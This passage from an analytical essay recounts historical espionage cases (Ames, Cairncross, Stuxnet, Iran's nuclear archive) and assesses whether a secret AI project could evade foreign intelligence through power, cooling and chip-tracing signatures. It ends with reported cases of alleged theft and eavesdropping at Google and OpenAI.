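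The losses were obvious almost immediately because the KGB arrested source after source. By the end of 1985, the CIA's Soviet division knew that Howard could not have betrayed them all, but it still took more than eight years to arrest Ames. The CIA first gave the problem to a team of four, which did not draw up a list of suspects. The KGB also spread false explanations and used captured sources to suggest that they were free and well. An AI project might get no warning, because a stolen technique remains in its files and nobody disappears.

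In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team counted 198 employees with access to the lost cases and picked out 29 for closer attention. One spy among 198 people is about 0.5 per cent, the higher of the two rates used earlier to illustrate the headcount formula. This figure is not evidence of a typical rate, because investigators counted those people only after the cases had been lost.

Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, but he paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. A colleague who knew that his wife's family was not rich reported his spending in November 1989. An investigator soon found large cash transactions and no record of a mortgage, then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. The CIA did not examine Ames's bank and credit card records properly until 1992, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994. According to the Los Angeles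 Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu*, his betrayals led to at least ten deaths. Because it was Ames's spending that drew his colleague's attention, a spy who saved his money or refused payment might have avoided detection for longer.

Compartmentalisation may have limited the damage. In January 1986 the CIA sharply cut the number of people who could see new Soviet cases, and those cases seemed to survive. But Ames had left the branch for language training a few months earlier and moved to Rome that summer, so his absence may partly explain this. The new cases' apparent survival also led some officials to conclude that the cause of the earlier losses was no longer a problem.

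### A secret kept from Germany

John Cairncross was already a Soviet source when he joined Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in 1942. He told MI5 that Soviet intelligence had recruited him in 1936 (The National Archives, *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*). According to files released in 2025, his controller had encouraged him to join either the codebreakers or the foreign intelligence service (Sigint Historian, *More Detail on Cairncross at Bletchley Park*, 2025). He is therefore a much clearer example of a placed agent than George Koval, whom the US Army sent to the Manhattan Project by chance.

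Vetting had little chance of catching him. In the mid-1930s Soviet intelligence looked for bright communists at leading universities and told them to break off contact with other communists before seeking influential jobs. MI5's *The Soviet threat between the wars* says the service did not know about this strategy at the time.

Cairncross worked in Hut 3, which turned decrypted German messages into intelligence reports. Few of his colleagues elsewhere at Bletchley could have passed on anything comparable. Sigint Historian's *Personnel Security at Bletchley Park* (2022) gives an "educated guess" that at most 15 per cent of the staff worked on intercepted material to produce intelligence, and perhaps only 2 per cent created or handled the finished product. Bletchley had about 9,000 staff at its peak, so 2 per cent would be roughly 180 people. This group, the one a foreign service most wanted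 to reach, was about the same size as the group with access to the CIA's lost cases.

Sources disagree about how much Cairncross helped the Soviet Union. He allegedly passed on 5,832 documents, and popular accounts credit him with helping the Soviets win the Battle of Kursk in 1943. Sigint Historian calls this "risible", because the documents contained fragments of information and would have reached Moscow days or weeks late. When Cairncross first told MI5 about the battle, he said it was Kharkov. The more valuable secret may have been that Britain could break high-grade German ciphers and used machines to do so. This was short enough to remember, and Soviet codemakers could use it to judge whether their own ciphers were safe.

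Cairncross also passed on descriptions of some colleagues. His controller once asked whether another official would be worse off financially after moving to the codebreakers, which a service would want to know about a possible recruit. In 1949 Cairncross invited a former colleague to lunch and asked whether Britain was having as much success with Soviet ciphers as it had had with German ones. The colleague gave a vague answer.

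Secrecy may have hampered MI5 as well. In 1943 it was tapping the telephone of a family with several suspected Soviet agents, and heard that the husband of one of them, an air force officer, was "now in Bletchley". Somebody marked the phrase on the transcript, but nobody inquired further. Sigint Historian thinks the MI5 officer probably did not know what happened at Bletchley.

Cairncross left for Britain's foreign intelligence service after about a year. MI5 questioned him in 1951 after finding his notes at the home of Guy Burgess, another Soviet spy. According to the Nuclear Museum, he denied spying but agreed to resign. He confessed in 1964.

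Germany apparently never learned that Bletchley could read its ciphers. It kept relying on them until the end of the war, which it would hardly have done with a good source there. *Security at Bletchley Park* (Sigint Historian, 2022) notes that most of the staff said little in public for about thirty years. But their discretion gave no protection against a colleague who was already working for Moscow.

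### A contractor and a warehouse in Iran

A service that wants to damage a project may not need to recruit any of its scientists. Stuxnet was a computer program that sabotaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Security researchers found copies in 2010 and published detailed analyses, but how it first reached Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection, is known only from press reports.

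*How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports that the CIA and Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, asked Dutch intelligence for help in 2004. The Dutch had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into the Iranian nuclear site by posing as a mechanic for a front company. Iran had been suspicious of an earlier front company, which never got in, according to *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (NL Times, 2019). The engineer made several visits with the second company and collected information that helped the Americans and Israelis adapt Stuxnet. In about September 2007, he brought Stuxnet into the site on a USB stick.

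The story rests on four unnamed intelligence sources, according to The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program*. It changed in 2024, when a Dutch newspaper investigation named the man who planted the program as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer based in Dubai and married to an Iranian (summarised in Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent*, 2024). The two accounts may describe different people, or the later one may correct the earlier. Modderkolk worked on both, so where they agree, they don't fully independently confirm each other.

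Estimates of the damage vary, but The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* puts it at about 2,000 ruined centrifuges and a delay of up to a couple of years. If the reports about the engineer are broadly right, a visiting technician did more harm than many scientists could have done by passing on documents.

The theft of Iran's nuclear archive is better documented, though not in every respect. Israel says its agents broke into a Tehran warehouse on the night of 31 January 2018, cut open safes, and took tens of thousands of pages and many computer discs about past nuclear weapons research. It displayed the material that April, and outside experts have since examined some of the documents. Iran at first called the story a fabrication, but in 2021 its outgoing president, Hassan Rouhani, said Israel had stolen the secrets.

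The details of the raid come mainly from Israeli officials, who had an interest in making it sound impressive. They told journalists that the team knew which safes to open first. If so, somebody had probably described the warehouse to them, or Israel had watched it closely, but the published evidence doesn't show which. The raid was a single theft rather than a lasting penetration, although it may have depended on one. Iran had gathered the files in an inconspicuous building with few guards, so the thieves could take a large part of the programme's records in one night.

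### Attempts that failed

After the losses of 1985, the CIA and FBI wanted to know who had betrayed their sources. In 1987 they began a worldwide effort to recruit Soviet intelligence officers who might know, and expected to pay them a lot of money. The programme ran until Ames's arrest and produced "relatively marginal results", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The KGB therefore seems to have protected the name of its best American source for years against two wealthy services that were looking for it. But a public report would probably not mention a source still in danger in Russia, so the programme may have done better than the committee could say.

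A service can also lose sources it already has. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. American officials disagreed about whether a traitor had identified the sources or China had broken into the system the CIA used to communicate with them. Foreign Policy reported in 2018 that the system had serious flaws and that about 30 sources had died. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give China defence secrets, but the public case did not establish that he had caused the losses.

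Both explanations involve a weakness on the CIA's side that exposed many sources at once. If ten sources share a communication system or are named in the same file, a service can lose all ten through a single breach. A guarded project may therefore learn more about spies on its staff from a source in the opposing service than from watching the staff, as the Soviet Union did in Tolkachev's case.

### The cases that nobody can count

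The table compares the cases by the size of the group that mattered, as far as anyone has published it.

| Case | Group with access | Way in | Time undetected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolkachev | an office of 25, but he also used a shared library | volunteer | about 7 years | former CIA officer betrayed him; executed |
| Cairncross at Bletchley Park | perhaps 2% of staff | placed agent | about 9 years after he joined, and 15 after his recruitment | suspected in 1951; confessed in 1964 |
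| Ames | 198 people with access to the lost cases | volunteer | almost 9 years | caught through his spending; life in prison |
| Natanz engineer | unknown | contractor from a front company (press reports) | identity disputed; Stuxnet found about 3 years after his reported delivery | no public record of an arrest for it |
| Iranian nuclear archive | unknown | break-in, perhaps with inside information | one night for the theft | Israel displayed the documents |
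| CIA sources in China | unknown | traitor, broken communications or both (press reports) | unknown | China killed or imprisoned many of the sources |

These six cases show that an intelligence service can penetrate a small, vetted group and stay there for years, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed. We know about all six because something went badly wrong for one side and the story became public. Services have good reason to hide sources who were never exposed, and a project that turned away a spy may not have realised it or may have kept quiet.

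The published record could make spying look far easier than it is and still leave out some of the most damaging spies. Suppose that services made 100 attempts against small, guarded groups and succeeded in ten (invented figures). If historians later learned of five of the successes but only three of the 90 failures, they would calculate a success rate of 63 per cent instead of 10, and they would still not know about half of the successful penetrations.

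Tolkachev could easily have ended up in either of the missing groups. If the CIA had ignored him once more in March 1978, he would probably have given up, and his institute might now look as if no foreign service had penetrated it. If Howard and Ames had stayed loyal and Tolkachev had retired safely, the CIA would have had good reason to keep his name secret.

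## Can a small AI project be hidden from foreign intelligence?

A foreign service can't recruit a source in a project it has never heard of, so hiding the project's existence would be an excellent defence if it worked. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that it would. He noted that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because almost nobody expected superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) any time soon. But he thought the major agencies would probably start monitoring the people and groups doing relevant research if prestigious scientists came to believe that superintelligence might be close.

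Bostrom argued that the difficulty of monitoring AI projects depends on the state's aim. A state that only wants to keep track of the leader may need to watch just the few best-resourced projects, whereas a state that wants to prevent all AI development has to watch many small groups and individuals. He expected AI research to be harder to monitor than capital-intensive work because it required only a personal computer. This part of his argument is out of date, because the leading AI projects now need data centres that cost billions of dollars, which makes them easier to monitor.

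Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, calls the passage politically naive, partly because it assumes that technology firms were not already closely tied to national security agencies. The more relevant problem here is that an intelligence service can follow the best-resourced projects only if it knows which ones they are, and a secret project would try to hide its resources as well as its results.

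### What gave earlier secret programmes away

In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign physics journals in a Voronezh library for responses to his discovery, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. He found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

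The physicists had stopped publishing to keep their work from Germany. Flerov inferred from their silence that a project existed, but he could not tell how far it had got. Because he reached this conclusion without the early spy reports, it gave Soviet leaders some reason to believe those reports, which Beria distrusted. It is unclear how much Flerov's letter influenced Stalin.

American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb but misjudged its progress. On 1 July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could not build one before mid-1951. The Soviets tested their first bomb eight weeks later, and the Americans found out because an Air Force plane collected radioactive debris from the test over the North Pacific.

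The Soviet Union went to great lengths to hide its atomic project. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes ten closed cities that did not appear on maps, where the authorities censored the post and restricted travel. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, asked to move the first plutonium complex to a lakeside because steam from cooling towers would have given away the original site. The authorities kept German scientists away from weapons work and made them wait two years before going home, but the scientists still gave the West much of its initial information about the project's sites, staff and technical direction.

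Historians disagree about why the CIA's estimate was wrong. Vince Houghton blames the break-up of America's centralised wartime atomic intelligence effort, but Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, who review his book in *Book Review Roundtable*, find this unconvincing. One of them, Timothy McDonnell, points out that the United States became confident that Germany was not building a bomb only after it had invaded and reached German scientists and laboratories, which it could not do in the Soviet Union. Others blame the assumption that Soviet science was backward, and the exclusion of American scientists who might have challenged it. These explanations fit together fairly well, since analysts with little evidence from inside a programme have to rely more on their assumptions. The CIA's date was also close to Holloway's estimate of when the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without stolen designs.

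Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, shows that an enormous programme can stay largely hidden. The Soviet Union set it up in the early 1970s, around the time it signed the treaty banning such weapons. According to its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. Western agencies suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, especially after an anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. But they understood little about Biopreparat until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Biopreparat also did civilian work on vaccines and medicines, which gave its laboratories and fermenters an innocent explanation.

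In about 2001 Syria began building a nuclear reactor hidden inside a plain building near the Euphrates. By 2006 American analysts had spotted the building in satellite images, but they couldn't establish its purpose. The Syrians had disguised its shape with extra walls and a false roof, and they ran buried pipes to the river for cooling water, so the site had no cooling tower. In the spring of 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer, and it bombed the building that September. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, but the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that it very likely was.

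A satellite could photograph the sites in both of these later cases. But analysts had no reason to reject the cover story until they got one from a person in one case and from stolen photographs in the other.

### The signatures of an AI project

An AI project at the largest scale would have trouble hiding its electricity use. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists the biggest operating site, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. That would run about 730,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, based on the figure of about 130 megawatts per 100,000 chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Nearly all of this power ends up as heat, which the site has to get rid of.

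*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how these signatures fade as a site shrinks. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside | Can satellites pick it out, if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | very large cooling plant | yes |
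| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | with difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | a few ordinary air-conditioning units | no; it fits in a 12-metre container |

A site with 10,000 chips stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for its building. The site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and just 3 per cent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. An automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample, but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public.

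Electricity records are less distinctive. A data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A service that found an unexplained load of 10 megawatts would have a place to investigate, but not proof of an AI project. The project could also generate its own power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

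A state could also hide the building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site for 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible. The sea would carry away the heat, much as Kurchatov's lake did. The biggest obstacle is that large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. An underground site would be much easier to maintain. An ordinary industrial building would be even easier to set up, because its deliveries and staff would not seem unusual.

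Chip purchases also leave a trace, but it is much easier to learn who bought a chip than where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified sites housing only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI searched only for large sites, so a wider search would find more.

Some buyers publish procurement documents that list the chips they want, even when the number is too small for satellites to detect. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a Chinese state institute's contract for four Nvidia A100s, which the United States bars from export to China, and a university's tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement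 documents that the Chinese military published.

A secret project would avoid public tenders and might buy chips through smugglers or front companies. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The wide range shows how much outsiders can miss, but smuggling still leaves enough traces for them to estimate its scale, and each middleman is another person who could talk.

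Researchers who fall silent or move are the closest equivalent to what Flerov noticed. Bostrom thought it would not be too difficult to identify most of the capable people with a serious, long-standing interest in artificial general intelligence. But silence is less revealing than it was in 1942, because AI companies already keep much of their research private. Suppose 400 of 2,000 well-known researchers stop publishing each year for ordinary reasons (invented figures). Another 20 would hardly change the total. But if those 20 all worked on similar problems, left their jobs within a few months of each other and moved to the same town, a service that followed individual careers would probably notice.

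A project could reduce this risk by leaving its staff with their existing employers or letting them keep publishing less sensitive work. But staff who stayed with their employers would keep their old offices, colleagues and conference invitations, which would make it hard to maintain the closed team that would best resist recruitment.

### Few researchers, many chips

Cutting the research team from 2,000 people to 20 does little to reduce the other signatures. A training run on 100,000 chips needs the same electricity and cooling however many people design it. Workers also have to build the facility, connect the power and replace broken parts.

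The Soviet Union had more than 20,000 prisoners working at its plutonium city in late 1947. To stop them talking, it made them finish their sentences in remote camps and then sent them to live in distant regions. An AI project in most countries would have to rely on confidentiality agreements and on telling its builders as little as possible.

The footprint can still shrink considerably. Between large training runs, a team can test ideas on far fewer chips, or work on theory with almost none. Some complete training runs are also fairly small. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips for the final run of its V3 model. At the H100 rate, those chips would draw less than 3 megawatts, well below the level at which satellites can reliably detect a site.

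Better techniques also help a project to hide. If efficiency triples every year, as discussed earlier, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, which is close to the satellite limit. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that as the necessary computing shrinks, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of an AI treaty to become unworkable. These gains mostly help a state that would be content to have today's best capabilities in two years. A project that wants to stay ahead of everybody else has to compete with rivals that apply the same gains to much larger data centres.

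A commercial data centre may be the best place to hide the project. A secret project with 10,000 chips would use only about 1.4 per cent of the power at a site the size of Colossus 2, and the company's ordinary business would explain the building, cooling and purchases. This protects the project from satellites but brings it closer to people who could discover it. The site's engineers might notice machines they were not allowed to touch, and the company's managers would need some explanation for them.

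Outsiders can misjudge progress even without deliberate concealment. IFP's *The H20 Problem* notes that DeepSeek's rise surprised many American policymakers, although the company published its methods and trained its models largely on chips Nvidia sold to China legally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total computing power, but its estimate varies widely. A government might therefore know about every large AI data centre in a rival state and still be wrong about how good the rival's next model will be.

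### How long could it stay hidden?

Published estimates tend to address how much computing a state could hide, rather than how soon somebody would find it. The best-known recent work comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes a hypothetical agreement under which America and China inspect each other's data centres. A passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* estimates, with an 80 per cent interval, that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving America unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both governments act competently.

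Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises the calculation as showing that about 98.5 per cent of existing chips would be traced. It adds that a project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. This estimate does not cover how long it would take somebody to discover the project. The group also acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects, and says its members had different intuitions about them.

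The two periods are connected, though, because a slower project gives its opponents more time to look for it. Replacing the number of people in the headcount formula with the number of years, and *p* with a constant yearly chance of discovery, gives the chance that the project is discovered in that time. The rates in the table are invented.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Within 2 years | Within 10 years |
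|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 36% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 99.9% |

A project that needed only two years would therefore have a reasonable chance of finishing undetected, even against a fairly capable service. A ten-year project would stay hidden only if the services looking for it were unlucky or bad at detecting such projects.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is one of the few works to attach a period to detection. It asks how many chips inspectors would have to examine in a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a serious violation. If *V* of the world's *N* chips are breaking the rules, and inspectors pick *s* chips at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *V*/*N*)^*s*. Setting this to 90 per cent gives

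*s* ≈ 2.3 × *N* ÷ *V*.

Inspectors would need to examine about 58,000 chips a year if 100,000 of the world's chips were in violation, and about 580,000 if 10,000 were. These figures assume 2.5 billion chips worldwide, which is deliberately high. For the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts, the same formula gives about 470 and 4,700 a year.

These small numbers hold only if inspectors can choose any chip in the world, and a secret project would keep its chips off the inspectors' list. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough effort to trace their owners, which is more than enough to fill another Colossus 2. They consider it difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

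Both sets of estimates also assume an agreement that lets states inspect data centres or demand records. A foreign service acting alone would have less access, though it could break laws that inspectors have to obey. The historical cases give some idea of what such services have achieved. The Soviet Union had reports about British and American bomb research before the Manhattan Project was properly under way, but Syria's reactor stayed hidden for about six years and Biopreparat for more than 15. Four cases are far too few to show how long a secret project typically stays hidden, and they leave out any programme that nobody has found.

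### Seeing the building and knowing what runs in it

A satellite image may show that a data centre exists, how big it is and roughly when it will be ready. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on permits and company statements. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a secret model.

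A power meter could help reveal a hidden AI project. Thousands of chips training one model tend to work in step, so the site's power use rises and falls in a pattern that ordinary customer traffic does not produce. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests software that looks for this pattern at a site whose operator claims only to run finished models for users. The software works against most attempts at disguise, and the disguises that hinder it make training slower or less effective.

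The software examines short stretches of data, so a long training run gives it many chances to detect the activity. Suppose that it wrongly flags 1 per cent of stretches when no training is happening, and flags 4 per cent (an invented figure) during a well-disguised run. After 100 stretches, the expected totals are one flag without training and four with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. After 1,000 stretches, they are ten and 40, which is too large a difference to be chance. Even the best-disguised runs in the tests produced flags at several times the false-alarm rate, so the method should catch such runs eventually.

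An electricity meter can reveal AI training only if it takes at least two readings a second, so a monthly bill is no use. An inspector could install such a meter with the owner's permission. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* distinguishes this kind of monitoring from what a state can do alone, and explains that the owner might refuse because equipment that checks compliance can also collect military secrets. A spy would have to get into the utility's systems or plant a device near the site. Even then, the readings would show that training was taking place but not what the model could do.

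Finding a hidden project may require a human source. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews as ways to gain confidence that no secret project exists. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but will also flood the world with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. The journal may be biased toward the agency's traditional work, but the cases of Biopreparat and the Syrian reactor support the argument.

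Someone outside the research team could reveal the project to a foreign service that knew nothing about it. An electrician could report that part of a commercial data centre was off limits, and a chip dealer's accountant might know that the buyer did not really exist. To find out how far the project had got, the service would need a source who saw the model's test results. In a team of twenty, it would again face the problem of recruiting one of a few carefully chosen people.

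An intelligence service that finds nothing may have missed a well-hidden project, or there may be no project. During the Second World War, senior American officials repeatedly played down evidence that Germany had no significant bomb programme, because missing a real one would have been so dangerous. A government that feared a secret AI project could play down similar evidence for years, and satellite images of ordinary warehouses would not prove it wrong.

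## What is known about espionage against AI companies so far?

As of early December 2026, no court verdict that still stands has established that a foreign intelligence service had a source inside a leading AI company. A jury has convicted one engineer of stealing AI secrets, prosecutors have charged another with secretly recording meetings, and companies and newspapers have described several other incidents. The strength of the evidence varies widely.

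| Kind of evidence | What it concerns | Link to a foreign state |
|---|---|---|
| Court finding | Linwei Ding stole trade secrets from Google | a jury found one, but the judge overturned that part of the verdict |
| Criminal charge | Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly recorded meetings at OpenAI | contacts with Saudi officials, but no charge of acting for them |
| Company and government statements | malicious emails to OpenAI staff; Chinese firms copying American models through their answers | suspected or alleged |
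| Press reports | a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages; training that warns staff about spies | none established |
| Opinion | Jacob Coxon's claim that Chinese spies work at OpenAI and Anthropic | asserted without public evidence |

### The engineer who copied Google's designs

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single supercomputer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and they presented over 2,000 pages of evidence at trial. A state that wanted to train its own large models could have used such designs for years,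 though the charges did not concern model weights.

Google took about 18 months to notice Ding's uploads. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* follows the original indictment, which alleges that Ding disguised the files by passing them through a note-taking program. In December 2023, seven months after the main series of uploads ended, Google learned that he had uploaded some files, and an internal investigator questioned him. Ding said he wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned that he had presented his own company to investors in China, and the FBI searched his home and cloud account.

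There had been other signs. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts the prosecutors' case that a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered him a job as chief technology officer, and that he founded another, Zhisuan, in 2023. He told Google about neither. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his ID card to make it look as if he was at the office. In a team of twenty, somebody would probably have noticed he was away.

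In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the seven espionage convictions because he found insufficient evidence of this (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*).

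The timing was crucial because the espionage counts concerned May 2022 to April 2023, but Ding did not apply to a Chinese government-backed talent programme until late 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding that the trial gave "no indication" that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria called it a "rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime.

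Ding's trade-secret convictions stand, although he is appealing. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. He also received two years of supervised release and must pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low for such a "systematic, brazen" theft.

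It is unclear whether anyone in China received the files. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint in October still described him as convicted of giving the material to China, which is more than the surviving part of the verdict establishes. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the United States imposed sanctions that month on five Chinese entities tied to him. The government can impose sanctions without meeting the standard of proof that prosecutors failed to meet on the espionage counts.

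### The recorder behind the television

Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, with one count of intercepting oral communications, an offence under a recording statute. They have not charged him with espionage, stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. He has pleaded not guilty.

Alfozan had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that it had been installed about two days earlier. Alfozan had no authority to use the room or attend meetings there.

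*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the investigation using the FBI's affidavit. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near it on ten days in September. About six weeks before staff found the recorder, he allegedly asked an internal AI assistant at OpenAI which rooms hosted important meetings. The FBI says a camera later placed in the room filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. Agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket.

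At first nobody knew whether the recorder had captured anything, because OpenAI could not recover or decrypt the files on its memory card. By late November prosecutors had a much stronger case. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times report, describes a court filing about more than 160 hours of recordings on Alfozan's laptop. The recordings allegedly include at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. Prosecutors also accuse Alfozan of photographing a confidential document about a deal with another company.

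The filing alleges that he recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks of September. If so, most of the recording happened before 28 September, when the device that staff found was installed. OpenAI's routine check found that device quickly but may have missed weeks of earlier eavesdropping. The indictment covers only 28 September to 5 October, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*.

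Prosecutors have described several links between Alfozan and the Saudi government. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports their claim that a member of the royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They also allege that he was in touch with the Saudi communications minister and searched for internal information about OpenAI's meetings with the minister's officials. His wife and baby flew out the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for. His lawyers say the official is a relative by marriage and that his wife left because of a visa problem, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*.

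These contacts fit a source working for a foreign service, but they also fit an ambitious engineer looking for business in his home country. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, and the minister had openly attended a round table Alfozan hosted. In October the prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both. A month later they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

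On 24 November a judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that by early December the government was asking a judge to order him back into custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026), but the defence plans to seek a delay.

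OpenAI said it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). He allegedly needed a hidden recorder because the company kept him out of the meetings. He might have attended them if he had worked on an undivided team of thirty.

A clearer Saudi case involved Twitter, which was not a frontier AI developer. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia by passing on private information about users who criticised the kingdom. Prosecutors accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of similar spying, but he left the United States before they could charge him. Prosecutors have cited his departure as a reason to keep Alfozan in custody.

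### Intrusions and attempted intrusions

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, but the theft could still have been valuable, since staff may well discuss important techniques in such a forum.

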